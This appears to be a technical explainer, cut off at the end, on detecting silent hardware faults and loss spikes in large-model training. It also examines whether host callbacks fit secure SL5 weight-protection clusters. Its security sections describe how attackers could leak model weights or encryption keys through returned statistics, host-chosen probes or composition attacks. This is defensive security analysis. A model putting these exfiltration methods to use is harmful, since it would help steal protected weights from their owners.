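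Engineers can tell a race condition from a hardware fault by repeating the step many times on the suspect chip and another one, because a race condition can recur on any chip while a hardware fault stays with one. Rare faults take many replays to find, about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the chip fails in 0.1% of replays. If the original run saved a small fingerprint of each intermediate result, engineers can compare these with the replay's and find the original error even if the fault doesn't recur.

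### Why the comparison needs deterministic kernels

Two healthy chips can also give different results, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In bf16, $(256 + 1) + 1$ is 256, but $256 + (1 + 1)$ is 258. GPU programs (kernels) often add numbers in whatever order the threads finish.

Fixing the random seeds doesn't prevent this. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes seeded reproducibility, which adds little overhead, from bitwise determinism, which also requires deterministic kernels. ByteDance engineers turned off the automatic selection of the fastest kernel, rewrote some kernels to add in a fixed order, and made GPUs combine gradients over the network the same way every time. Otherwise, a broken network card can change the order of addition and therefore the loss.

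Zheng and colleagues report that these changes altered the step time by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Teams that don't write their own kernels may see a larger slowdown.

The need for determinism also limits how far engineers can shrink the test. When the ByteDance team scaled a job down from 128 GPUs to 64, the loss changed more than it had with a faulty GPU, because the training framework splits and fuses operations differently at different scales.

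### How Megatron-LM automates the test

Megatron-LM's rerun after a NaN loss is the first stage of a built-in version of this procedure, which is off by default. An engineer adds a check to the training loop, as in this example adapted from NVIDIA's documentation:

```python
rerun_state_machine.validate_result(
    result=loss,
    rejection_func=torch.isnan,
    message="loss is NaN",
    tolerance=0.001,
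    fatal=True,
)
```

If the loss is NaN, the program goes through these steps:

1. It rewinds the data, restores the random number generators and runs the forward and backward passes again on the same GPU. The optimizer has not yet changed the weights.
2. If the result differs from the original by more than the tolerance, the program reports a transient error.
3. If the result is the same, the program saves a checkpoint and exits with code 16, which means that the job should resume elsewhere to settle the question.
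4. The restarted job runs the step on a different GPU. A different result means a persistent error in the original GPU. The same result means that the value was correct for that input, however strange it looks.

With `fatal=True`, the job stops once it has a diagnosis. If the scheduler restarts it on the suspect GPU, the program detects this and has to try again.

The default tolerance is zero, which requires deterministic calculations. The 0.001 in the example allows a 0.1% difference on systems that are not fully deterministic. That tolerance would also hide many real faults, since most of the faulty machines in Ma and colleagues' pre-training tests barely changed the loss.

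The mechanism starts only when a value fails its check. It can check for NaNs and for values far above the largest in a sample of 100. NVIDIA's configuration example for Megatron Bridge, a related library, labels the feature experimental, turns the spike check off and sets its threshold to 10 times that largest value. If normal losses are around 0.9, the K2 Team's jump to 18 would trigger such a check, but their typical spike, a rise of about 0.2, would not.

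The diagnosis compares only one number per run. No activations or gradients go to the host, although the checkpoint in step 3 contains the weights.

### Checks that don't wait for an alarm

Most of the ByteDance incidents raised no alarm, so a rerun triggered by a NaN would have missed them. Lei and colleagues found them with checks that run all the time. One is a checksum for matrix multiplication. For any matrices $A$ and $B$, adding up each row of $AB$ gives the same result as multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$:

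$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}11\\15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93, as they should. If a fault turned the 22 into 26, the first row would add up to 45. The second calculation takes much less compute than the multiplication it checks.

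In bf16, ordinary rounding can cause larger checksum mismatches than a hardware fault does. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect errors reliably. Altenbernd and Wiesner suggest that those faults lay outside the matrix units. Rounding may also have contributed, because Lei and colleagues never located a fault with checksums of bf16 outputs. Their own method sums the fp32 values that the GPU holds before rounding them to bf16. In tests with artificial errors, the errors had to be about 10,000 times as large for checksums of bf16 outputs to detect them comparably well.

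The other check costs even less, because it uses work that the program already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. With deterministic kernels, both versions should be identical. The accelerator can reduce each one to a small fingerprint by combining the bits of all its values with XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For an fp32 array in JAX, this takes a few lines:

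```python
def fingerprint(x):
    bits = jax.lax.bitcast_convert_type(x, jnp.uint32)
    return jax.lax.reduce(bits, jnp.uint32(0),
                          jax.lax.bitwise_xor, tuple(range(x.ndim)))
```

One flipped bit in billions of values changes the fingerprint. The order of the values doesn't matter, so each accelerator can process its own slice. But two flips in the same bit position cancel out, so *TrainSDC* adds a second fingerprint that depends on each value's position.

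This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings found the other six. When a checksum looked suspicious, the GPU recomputed the affected part in time it would otherwise have spent waiting for other GPUs. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%. It can mistake a software bug for a hardware fault, though, as when one mismatch came from a bug that wrote data outside its allotted memory.

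Large runs also train many copies of the model on different data. After a spike or crash, Zheng and colleagues look for a faulty GPU by giving two halves of the cluster the same data and comparing fingerprints at the points where one group of layers passes its results to the next. This comparison identifies the group of machines containing the fault in fewer than 100 steps. Training resumes without that group in under an hour, and a more detailed replay then finds the faulty GPU.

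NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM to Megatron Bridge Guide* describes a simpler cross-replica check in Megatron, which compares fingerprints of the replicas' weights at regular intervals. It can catch a replica whose weights have diverged from the others'. But if a GPU computes a wrong gradient before the replicas average their gradients, every replica applies the same bad update and their weights still match.

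Cloud operators also test machines between jobs. The platform in Ma and colleagues' study stressed the network and the arithmetic units, then ran a short training job and compared the output with known correct values. Such tests are useful but miss many faults. The vendor's diagnostics took hours and caught two of eight machines that had already produced errors in training. Lei and colleagues' system caught all eight, with ten training runs on each. A reboot can also make a faulty GPU pass every test, and in one case the fault returned a month later.

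### What a host callback would add

Detecting these faults mostly involves repeating calculations and comparing a few bytes, which accelerators can do themselves. Sending full tensors to the host would be far slower. In a test with a 50-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, Zheng and colleagues' system added 3.9% to the running time, while fingerprinting every tensor added 591%. Saving and comparing every tensor in full added about 175,000%, largely because the GPUs ran out of memory and had to copy the data to their hosts.

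Heavy probing can also hide the fault. Two of the defective GPUs made fewer errors when the team recorded their intermediate results, and NaNs appeared that weren't in the original run. Ma and colleagues found that one of their machines produced wrong gradients at every step when they synchronized it once per step, but rarely made errors when they stopped to compare every block. They suspect that the pauses reduced the load on the chip. A callback in every layer would cause similar pauses.

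Engineers did need raw values to find out what was wrong inside a chip. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a GPU gave wrong answers in a multiplication with a 768 × 2,048 output. The engineers plotted the wrong elements and found a regular pattern, mostly groups of four in a row, which suggested that a single part of the chip was faulty. They added an instruction that reported which execution unit had computed each wrong element, and it was always unit 94. That unit's matrix hardware failed, but its ordinary arithmetic was correct on the same inputs.

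In another case, a value saved in the forward pass had changed by the time the backward pass read it. The fingerprints revealed the mismatch, but only the two 32-bit patterns showed that exactly one bit had flipped. This pointed to the GPU's memory, whose error correction should have caught the flip but reported no error. Explaining the overwritten gradient in the Huawei Ascend case also required its actual bytes.

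Engineers can do this kind of work on a suspect GPU after removing it from the run. They may still need the run's real data, because some faults appear only for certain input values. That data can include the model's weights, since one of the inputs to a matrix multiplication is often a weight matrix.

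## Why would a secure training cluster forbid host callbacks?

Suppose engineers suspect that a faulty GPU has corrupted a weight matrix, and they print the matrix with a host callback. The callback leaves a readable copy of the matrix on an ordinary computer, and an attacker who controls that computer can steal it.

### What a callback permits

A host callback passes an array to a Python function in plaintext, so anyone who gets a copy can read it without a key. The function can do anything Python allows, such as saving the array to disk or sending it to another machine.

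`debug.callback` can only expose data, but `pure_callback` and `io_callback` also return a value to the graph, so whoever controls the host function can alter training as well as observe it.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly to keep a secret safe. If an accelerator can protect its own memory, this base can be little more than the chip, its firmware, the compiler and the training program. One callback adds the host function, the Python interpreter, every library the function loads, JAX's runtime and the host's operating system. A flaw in any of them could expose the arrays passed to the callback.

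Checking the compiled program in advance doesn't solve this, because the program contains only the host function's address, not its code. A reviewer can see that an array goes to the host, but not what the host will do with it.

### The SL5 draft standard

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, defines five security levels for protecting weights from theft. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for models that need protection from the most capable states.

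Thiergart and colleagues set out concrete rules for this level in March 2026. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their rules add to a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Codes such as SC-49 come from that catalog.

The document is version 0.1, and its rules may change. A workshop on AI data center security included a talk on it (NIST, 2026). MATS, a research training program, says the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with AI labs.

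An SL5 cluster has no connection to outside networks. Within it, isolated areas called Weight Enclaves contain the systems that work directly with protected weights, including training systems. Hosts and accelerators are both inside the enclave, but the rules also separate them from each other, and a callback crosses that boundary. If an engineer reads the callback's output at a desk elsewhere in the building, the data has also left the enclave.

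The draft never mentions host callbacks. It uses the words "call backs" only in a NIST passage about preventing data theft, where they refer to contact with an attacker's control servers. A ban on host callbacks is therefore inferred from rules written for other purposes.

### Which rules stand in the way

Host callbacks conflict most clearly with two rules that protect data from the host. SC-49 requires the accelerator to block the host from reading any memory that contains sensitive data, and the host must be unable to override this even with full administrator rights. SC-8(1) requires the accelerator to encrypt data before the host can access it, so a callback function would receive an encrypted array, which it couldn't print or analyze without the key.

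Read strictly, this could apply to the loss as well. The host normally receives the loss in plaintext and logs it, but the draft doesn't specify whether such a number counts as sensitive. If it does, the accelerator would have to encrypt it for a separate trusted system; otherwise, the host could read approved statistics directly. Training teams would need to know which applies before they could plan any monitoring.

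SI-7(15) requires accelerators to check a cryptographic signature on all code before running it, down to the programs for individual operations. Today's JAX callbacks conflict with this requirement because the program refers to the callback function by an address that changes. The changing address defeats JAX's compilation cache, and it would also invalidate a signature made in advance. Developers could probably fix this by having the program refer to the function by a permanent name.

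The same rule also requires that a compromised host be unable to misuse approved code to extract confidential information. An attacker might combine several individually harmless operations into a harmful sequence, which the draft calls a composition attack, so checking each operation separately isn't enough. A callback that returns a value makes these attacks harder to rule out, because the host then influences what the approved program computes next.

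PyTorch's eager mode has a similar problem even without probes, because the host controls the order of operations, and SI-7(15) is meant to deny the host that kind of control. A hook that leaves its result on the GPU may therefore be acceptable in a compiled program but not in eager mode.

Under CM-7(5), the organization has to test and sign all software in a Weight Enclave, including software on the hosts, before deploying it, and interactive coding environments are prohibited. These rules exclude `jax.debug.breakpoint()` and any print that an engineer types into a running job. An engineer could still propose a new version of the program with a print in it, but would have to wait for approval. Outside the enclaves, the draft allows unreviewed code in confined environments, so callbacks could remain available for small test models that don't need protection.

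The last relevant rule, SC-7(10), limits how fast data can leave the enclave, using hardware that software can't override. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit. If a team set it so that copying out the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model (750 gigabytes in bf16) would take a year, the limit would be about 24 kilobytes per second. At that speed, sending out one layer's activations from a single training step would take about 200 days, while sending only the largest activation from each of the 61 layers would take a hundredth of a second in total.

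This cap doesn't apply to the links between accelerators and hosts. If 4,096 accelerators each held an equal share of the weights, they could copy the full set to their hosts in about 4 milliseconds, at the 50 gigabytes per second assumed earlier. Once the weights were on the hosts, the cap would keep them from leaving the enclave quickly. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap as a backstop in case other defenses fail. They suggest putting systems that need large amounts of data inside the enclave and sending out only aggregated results.

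| Probe | Main obstacle under the draft |
|---|---|
| Interactive breakpoint | no interactive coding (CM-7(5)) |
| Print added during a run | new code needs testing and a signature first (CM-7(5), SI-7(15)) |
| Approved print or `debug.callback` | the host would receive plaintext (SC-49, SC-8(1)) |
| `pure_callback` or `io_callback` | the host would receive plaintext and could also influence the computation (SC-49, SC-8(1), SI-7(15)) |
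| PyTorch hook that reads a value on the host | the host would receive plaintext (SC-49, SC-8(1)) |
| PyTorch hook that leaves its result on the GPU | none in a signed, compiled program; in eager mode, the host controls the order of operations (SI-7(15)) |
| Statistic returned as an ordinary output | none in a signed program, if the host may read the statistic |
| Raw activations sent out of the enclave | the bandwidth cap (SC-7(10)) |

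### Confidential computing

Cloud providers already offer confidential computing, which runs code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the host's operating system can't read. The hardware also signs a report on exactly which code is running in the TEE. This process, called attestation, lets the owner of the weights withhold the decryption key until the report matches the approved program.

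Trusted execution environments (TEEs) disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Otherwise, someone outside the TEE could use these features to watch or alter the program. The paper covers running finished models and excludes training.

This protects against people looking in from outside, but it doesn't prevent the program from leaking its own data, and a callback is part of the program. The code in the TEE therefore needs an audit as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for the top two security levels, RAND requires code that is fixed in advance, audited and signed, and that uses the weights only as the AI workload needs. A callback that prints the gradient norm could plausibly pass such an audit, but one that accepts any array would be much harder to justify.

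The paper also warns about TEEs with a debug mode, in which an attacker could monitor the program. If a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. A debugging version of a training program would have the same problem. It would need the decryption key to load the failing model, which would make it as sensitive as the production version.

Whether a callback would still be useful depends on where the TEE is. In one design, only the accelerator has a TEE, and the host passes along encrypted data that it can't read, so a callback on the host would be useless. In another design, the host's CPU has its own TEE, where a program decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. A callback inside that TEE could read arrays much as it does today.

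### Graphcore's trusted extensions

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes a prototype that trains models without trusting the host. The prototype adds security hardware to a Graphcore accelerator, and data and weights are in plaintext only inside the chip.

A training job runs as follows:

1. The developer compiles the program in a separate, trusted environment. The compiled program determines every transfer between the chip and the host in advance.
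2. The chip produces an attestation report. The owners of the model and the training data check it and then release their keys to the chip.
3. The host stores and forwards encrypted data. The chip decrypts what it reads and encrypts everything it writes, including checkpoints and the finished model.

An engineer could presumably add a statistic as one more encrypted output, but would have to recompile the program, and the owners would have to approve the new version before releasing their keys again. The design provides no way for a callback to pass plaintext to a function on the host.

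The protection slowed longer jobs only slightly. The largest of three small image-recognition models took 1,123 seconds to train with it and 1,089 seconds without it, or about 3% longer. The smallest took 58% longer, mostly because of a one-time setup that would add little to a run lasting weeks.

However, the prototype used a single chip. It did not encrypt the links between chips, and Vaswani and colleagues had not yet implemented secure resumption from a checkpoint. Training a large language model would require both. The approach also relies on Graphcore's compiler planning all data movement in advance. On GPUs, the host's software controls execution throughout, so users have to trust it to get correct results.

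### What current hardware can't do

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that accelerators on the market don't meet the draft's requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, whereas SC-49 requires the accelerator to control its own isolation. Commercial products also aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

Current accelerators have no defense against composition attacks either. The draft describes two possible defenses. Firmware on the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, which would require the chip vendor's cooperation. Or developers could merge many operations into large fused kernels and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't need the vendor's help, but it could make the software more complex and would hide more intermediate values from engineers, as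 FlashAttention already does with attention scores.

Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such methods are feasible for training. They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029, because vendors have to design these features into a chip years before selling it.

The prospects are better for running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 inference facilities are possible with proven technology, but their fixed software and limited connectivity would make them unsuitable for many uses. Fixed software is a poor fit for training. The developers of InfiX-V1, for instance, changed their model partway through the run to stop its loss spikes.

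Banning callbacks wouldn't make up for missing hardware protection. An attacker who has compromised the host doesn't need a callback if the host can read the accelerator's memory directly or writes unencrypted checkpoints. A ban on such a cluster would still prevent some accidents, such as a weight matrix ending up in a log file, but it wouldn't stop the attackers SL5 is meant to defend against.

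### Could a team approve callbacks instead?

Callbacks are code, and a Weight Enclave already needs a procedure for approving code. A team could write a few callbacks, have them reviewed and signed, and allow no others. One callback might accept a single number and append it to a log, which reviewers could check in minutes.

This argument holds only if the reviewers would notice a deliberate leak and the function they approved is the one that runs. The accelerator can check signatures on its own code, but something else has to verify the host. Even a flawless callback depends on the Python interpreter and operating system, which are too large to check line by line.

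How much these assumptions matter depends on what the callback receives. If it receives only the gradient norm, an attacker who takes over the host learns no more than they would if the program returned that number as an ordinary output. The attacker could also take whole tensors if the callback received them. Limiting the size and type of data that reaches the host would therefore address the risk of theft more directly than banning callbacks. Callbacks that return a value to the training program would need a separate restriction, because even a small value can change the training.

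### Could the host be trusted?

A stronger objection to a ban is that the host is inside the enclave. It has no outside connection and runs only vetted software, and two authorized people must be present in the area at all times. If these measures work, sending a tensor to the host doesn't expose it to an attacker.

SC-49 assumes some of these measures may fail. Trusting the host means relying on every supplier of its hardware and software and on everyone who can modify it. Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough to keep out agents of a determined state, and say governments may have to help.

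Running the callback in a TEE on the host's CPU would require less trust, but the TEE can still contain a lot of software. If the TEE isolates a single process, the trusted software may include the training script, framework and compiler, according to Vaswani and colleagues. If it isolates a whole virtual machine, the trusted software may also include the driver and operating system.

The whole-machine approach is convenient because existing programs can move into the TEE largely unchanged. NVIDIA describes a version for containers, in which the workload runs inside an encrypted guest system and memory encryption keeps the host from reading the model. But the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), an industry group, warns that moving an unmodified virtual machine into a TEE may be less secure than separating out the sensitive operations and minimizing the code they depend on. Pattern Labs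 and Anthropic also prefer a TEE with less software in it, because an operating system and its services give attackers more to target.

On current NVIDIA hardware, however, the CPU's TEE is already part of the trusted base. If the TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, software inside it already handles them in plaintext. An approved callback in the same TEE would add some code to a large trusted base, but it wouldn't give the host's CPU access to a new kind of secret. The security case for a complete ban on such a cluster is therefore fairly weak. It is much stronger on accelerators that meet SC-49, where designers would have to weaken the isolation to make callbacks useful.

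Monitoring also has security benefits. RAND's 2024 report dealt only with theft and imitation of the weights, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also covers malicious modification and sabotage. The SL5 draft is meant to protect integrity and availability as well as secrecy. A saboteur who slightly corrupts the gradients could cause the same symptoms as a faulty GPU. A team that removed its diagnostics to prevent theft might miss the sabotage, unless it replaced them with checks that run on the accelerators.

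## What can summaries computed inside the graph replace?

A training step already returns the new weights, the optimizer's averages and the loss. It can also return a few hundred other numbers, which the host reads after the step finishes. These in-graph summaries don't need host callbacks because no host code runs during the step.

### Extra outputs of the training step

The NaN search above used a function, `loss_fn`, that returned one flag per layer along with the loss. Suppose it returns each layer's largest absolute activation instead. The full training step could then look like this:

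```python
@jax.jit
def train_step(params, opt_state, batch):
    (loss, peaks), grads = jax.value_and_grad(loss_fn, has_aux=True)(params, batch)
    norms = jnp.stack([optax.global_norm(g) for g in grads["layers"]])
    params, opt_state = update(params, opt_state, grads)
    return params, opt_state, {"loss": loss, "peak": peaks, "grad_norm": norms}
```

Setting `has_aux=True` lets `loss_fn` return something besides the loss. For a model with 61 layers, the dictionary in the last line contains 123 numbers. The compiled program has no pointer to a host function, so JAX can reuse it after a restart.

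Expert load (the number of tokens each expert received) and histograms (counts of values in fixed ranges) can be computed inside the graph in the same way. EasyDeL, a JAX training library, has a histogram object that can be used inside compiled functions and also stores the minimum, maximum, sum and sum of squares.

FlashAttention doesn't expose the largest attention score, but the program can compute an upper limit from the longest query and the longest key:

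$$|\text{score}| \le \frac{\max\|q\|\,\max\|k\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If the longest query and the longest key each have norm 100, and the attention heads have width $d_h = 128$, no score can exceed 884. The true maximum may be far lower, since the longest query and key may point in different directions.

Gradients of activations exist only during the backward pass, which JAX derives automatically. *Design: Grug Backward Flow Logging* (2026), a design note from the open language-model project Marin, gets them with functions like the earlier `show_grad` example. The backward rule of these functions records statistics such as the norm, the maximum and the share of finite values, and the training step returns them as outputs. Marin already logged the norms of weights and updates, but according to the note, weight norms usually reveal an unstable block too late and too indirectly.

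These gradients need rescaling to be interpretable. The loss is an average, so each token's gradient in a batch of 33.6 million tokens is divided by 33.6 million and looks as if it had vanished. Marin therefore also logs a version multiplied by the total weight of the tokens in the loss.

Levanter, the JAX library that Marin uses, can log from a compiled function through returned values or through a callback to the host. Levanter's *Trackers and Metrics* strongly recommends returned values because they are much faster, though it gives no measurements. So some teams have a reason to avoid callbacks for routine logging even without a security rule.

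### Combining statistics across accelerators

When arrays are sharded, the program has to combine the accelerators' local results. If the code treats all accelerators as one large device, the compiler adds the communication, according to JAX's documentation. If the code describes what each accelerator does, the programmer has to add the communication, for example with `jax.lax.psum`, which sums a value over the accelerators.

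| Statistic | Each accelerator computes | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | its local maximum | the largest one |
| Norm | its sum of squares | square root of the total |
| Mean | its sum and count | total sum divided by total count |
| Variance | its sum, sum of squares and count | mean of the squares minus the square of the mean |
| Histogram or expert load | its counts | total of each count |
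| Finite flag | true or false | true only if all are true |

If two accelerators hold slices of a gradient with norms 3 and 4, the norm of the whole gradient is 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Adding the norms would give 7 and averaging them would give 3.5, so OLMo-core, the PyTorch framework behind the open OLMo models, has a separate reduction type for norms. This calculation works only for slices of one gradient. If the accelerators hold gradients from different data, the program must average the gradients before computing the norm, because they can partly cancel.

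OLMo-core's `GAPMonitor` logs the maximum, mean and variance of gradients, activations and parameters throughout the model. For activations, it computes the variance within each sequence and averages the results, which takes less compute and is "probably good enough", according to a comment in the code. But if every activation is 1 in one sequence and −1 in another, this average is 0, while the variance over both sequences is 1. `GAPMonitor` also uses hooks that run outside the compiler, so it would need rewriting for a cluster that runs only complete, signed graphs.

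### What it costs to collect them

Reading every layer's output takes about 1.5 milliseconds under the assumptions used earlier for NaN flags. In large runs, combining the results over the network can take much longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a run on 6,144 GPUs that tracked activation statistics, expert loads and each layer's gradient and weight norms. The usual method combines each metric in a separate network operation, which took about 15 seconds per step in total. Measuring only every 100 steps reduced the average to 150 milliseconds per step but left 99 of every 100 steps unmeasured.

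Reflection then packed the metrics into a few large network operations. This cut the added time to about 1 second per measured step, so the team could log every 10 steps and add an average of only about 100 milliseconds per step.

The 4,096 GPUs that trained *Step 3.5 Flash* produced nearly 6 million metric messages per step, or about 1,500 per GPU. Combining them within the training loop would have taken several seconds and roughly doubled the step time. Instead, each process sent its metrics to a separate server, which combined them while training continued. This added about 100 milliseconds per step. In a secure cluster, this server would have to be inside the Weight Enclave, because it receives the metrics before they are combined.

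Smaller changes also help. By default, OLMo-core collects five steps' metrics at a time, because the host has to wait for the GPU whenever it reads them. d9d's *Async Metric Collection* describes a tool that combines metrics in a separate queue of GPU work, so the training loop doesn't have to wait.

Some statistics are themselves slow to compute. In *Second-Order, First-Class*, Korbit and Zanon (2026) timed one that compares the predicted and actual fall in the loss after each update. Computing it at every step made training a small network on one GPU 54% slower, and computing it every tenth step made training 12% slower. The network's steps took less than a millisecond, so the percentages would differ for a large language model.

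*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes a GPU program that computes a gradient norm for every training example while it performs the backward pass of a normalization layer. The program did not reduce training throughput, but it had to be custom-written.

### Runs monitored by a few numbers

The automatic monitor for the largest *K2-Horizon* model uses only the training loss. Every 30 minutes it reads the losses of the last 35 minutes and applies two tests:

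- If the loss stays above 0.97 for 10 consecutive steps and exceeds 1.2 at least once, the monitor restarts the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first of those steps.
- A looser test, with windows of 5 steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sends a notification.

This is crude, but the K2 Team completed 450,000 steps of pre-training with it and manual rollbacks. The jump to 18 triggers the restart test, but the typical one-step spike to 1.07 does not.

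The fixed thresholds suit only one range of losses. In the last 2,000 steps of phase 1, the loss averaged 0.88. Phase 2 used different data, and its loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end. If the thresholds had stayed the same, the looser test would have sent notifications almost constantly, and a single step above 1.2 could have caused a restart early in phase 2. The K2 Team notes that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts.

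The restart test could also miss a slow failure. If the loss climbed from 0.9 to 1.15 and stayed there, the monitor would send notifications but never restart the run. A NaN might not trigger either test, because any ordinary comparison with a NaN is false.

The monitor can also restart from the same checkpoint indefinitely. Near step 200,520, the run resumed from one checkpoint more than 40 times before rolling back to an earlier checkpoint got it past the problem. The K2 Team deliberately chose not to prevent such loops, so that engineers could tell from the repeated failures which checkpoint to examine.

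OLMo-core's `StabilityMonitor` flags a step if the loss or the gradient norm exceeds the mean of its previous 128 values by more than 6 standard deviations, so the threshold adapts to the run. It also reports the share of the last 10,000 steps that were flagged. OLMo-core calls this component a callback, but it is ordinary Python that runs on the host between steps, so a ban on host callbacks wouldn't affect it.

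The monitor includes spikes in its own mean and standard deviation, so it soon stops flagging a lasting jump. Suppose the loss jumps from 0.89 to 5.4 and stays there. After four flagged steps, the threshold has risen to 5.7, and the monitor stops flagging the spike. The same happens after four steps for any lasting jump that is large compared with the usual noise, so a spike of 151 steps would count as only four. A NaN is worse, because the monitor doesn't flag it, and it makes the mean undefined for the next 128 steps. The rolling median that the K2 Team used for its later analysis avoids the first problem.

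`StabilityMonitor` only records spikes. Another part of OLMo-core, `SkipStepOptimizer`, applies a similar rule on the accelerator and returns 1 to apply the update or 0 to skip it, without the host having to read anything first. If an optimizer multiplies its update by this factor, a NaN in the update stays NaN even when the factor is 0, so the program needs a separate NaN check.

Engineers can detect trouble from a few numbers without learning its cause. In a 2025 account of training a 32-billion-parameter model, Marin reports that jumps in the size of the weight updates always preceded loss spikes. The team tried stricter gradient clipping, skipping outlier steps and limiting the updates, but none of these made a large difference. The loss later spiked and did not fully recover. Skipping that step and changing the optimizer didn't solve the problem either.

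The spikes ended when the team added QK Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before the model compares them. After about 6.5 billion more tokens, the modified run had caught up and was slightly better. QK Norm was already common elsewhere, so the team found the fix through general knowledge rather than by diagnosing the spikes. Raw activations might have helped the team trace the spikes to the attention layers sooner, but the largest query and key norms in each layer might have been enough to do the same.

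Teams that track many such norms have to decide what is normal for each. Typical gradient sizes differ between parts of a model, so *GNMR* (2026) compares each part's gradient statistics with their own history and uses the result to control stability during training.

### How much could leak through the summaries

If the training step returns 20 four-byte statistics for each of 61 layers, it outputs 4,880 bytes per step, or about 2.2 gigabytes over 450,000 steps. The released weights of K2-Horizon's largest model take up 758 gigabytes, so even if every byte of the summaries encoded weights, an attacker would get only 0.3% of them.

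The result depends heavily on what the team chooses to return:

| Returned at every step | Bytes per step | Total over 450,000 steps | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 statistics per layer | 4,880 | 2.2 GB | 0.3% |
| the same, plus the token count of every expert | 49,424 | 22 GB | 2.9% |
| 20 statistics per layer from each of 4,096 accelerators | 20 million | 9 TB | 12 times as much |

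The second row is much larger because 58 of the model's layers have 192 experts each. Returning only two numbers per layer, such as the highest load and the entropy of the loads, would keep most of the data's value as a warning. The third row is closer to current practice. If each of the 6 million messages in *Step 3.5 Flash* contained one 4-byte number, they would total 24 megabytes per step. A team can keep such data inside the enclave and release only the combined statistics.

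Even the 0.3% figure can be misleading. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long, so it would fit into 8 of the 1,220 numbers that a single step returns. If the key decrypts a checkpoint that the attacker has already copied, those 32 bytes give the attacker all the weights. The accelerator therefore has to keep keys where the training program can't read them.

An attacker could also compress the weights. A 4-bit copy of the model would take up about 190 gigabytes, and the 2.2 gigabytes of summaries from one large run could hold 1.2% of that. If the secure cluster also stores small models, the summaries would have enough room for an entire one, since the weights of the 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model take up 2.2 gigabytes.

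The budget also covers only one run. About 345 jobs of this length, all with access to the same weights, could together return 758 gigabytes. Fine-tuning, experiments and steps repeated after a rollback would all count toward this total. A limit on the enclave's total output, such as the draft SL5 bandwidth cap, deals with this better than a limit on each job.

An attacker can use this capacity only by changing what the program returns. A correctly computed gradient norm reveals almost nothing about any single weight, but an attacker's code could return a different weight at every step under the label "layer 12 maximum". Reviewers therefore have to read the code that computes the summaries, which is easier to check than a host function with all its libraries because it is short and part of the signed graph.

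### What summaries miss

An engineer has to choose the summaries before compilation. To add another later, the engineer must change the graph, get the new version approved and restart the run. In the Beam run, the median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the typical total at about an hour.

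But large runs restart often anyway, so a new summary could usually wait a few hours for the next restart and would then add little downtime. The Beam run had 103 recoveries in about 20 days, or about five per day. In a secure cluster, getting the new summary approved would probably take longer than the restart.

An average over a whole batch can also hide a single bad token. If one of 33.6 million tokens has activations 1,000 times the usual size, the root-mean-square of the layer's output rises by only 1.5%. The maximum reveals the outlier, so a maximum and an average are more useful together than either is alone.

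A faulty chip that produces values of ordinary size is harder to find. Suppose 4,096 accelerators compute the same gradient and one of them gets the sign wrong. The average gradient shrinks by 0.05%, far less than its normal variation, and the maximum doesn't change. The fingerprints described earlier can catch such errors, which norms and maxima miss.

A program can recover some of this detail by returning the position of an extreme value along with its size. Four more bytes are enough to identify the sequence that contained the largest activation, or the accelerator with the largest local gradient norm. The host has the training data, so an engineer can read that sequence.

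### Choosing statistics during the run

The simplest remedy is to collect a broad, fixed set of statistics from the first day, like the one `GAPMonitor` collects. Most of the spike diagnoses described earlier began with a number that such a set would include, such as the output norm of a layer or expert. The set would also include the average size of queries and keys if the team measured inside the attention layers.

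An engineer can get more flexibility by making the choice an input to the compiled program. In this line, `watched` is an integer that the host passes in at each step, and only the layer with that number computes a histogram:

```python
hist = jax.lax.cond(i == watched, histogram, empty_histogram, x)
```

The output has the same shape either way, so changing `watched` doesn't require recompilation. Korbit and Zanon apply the same principle to statistics that run only at certain steps, returning a placeholder when a statistic is off. Marin's design note instead describes compiling a second version of the training step, which runs every 50 steps. On a secure cluster, both versions would need approval.

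Run-time choices need limits, because the host controls them and an attacker may control the host. If the host could choose which rows and columns the program takes a maximum over, it could read individual weights by selecting one row and one column at a time. Letting it choose only between whole layers is much safer, because every answer still combines millions of values.

### Saving tensors inside the enclave

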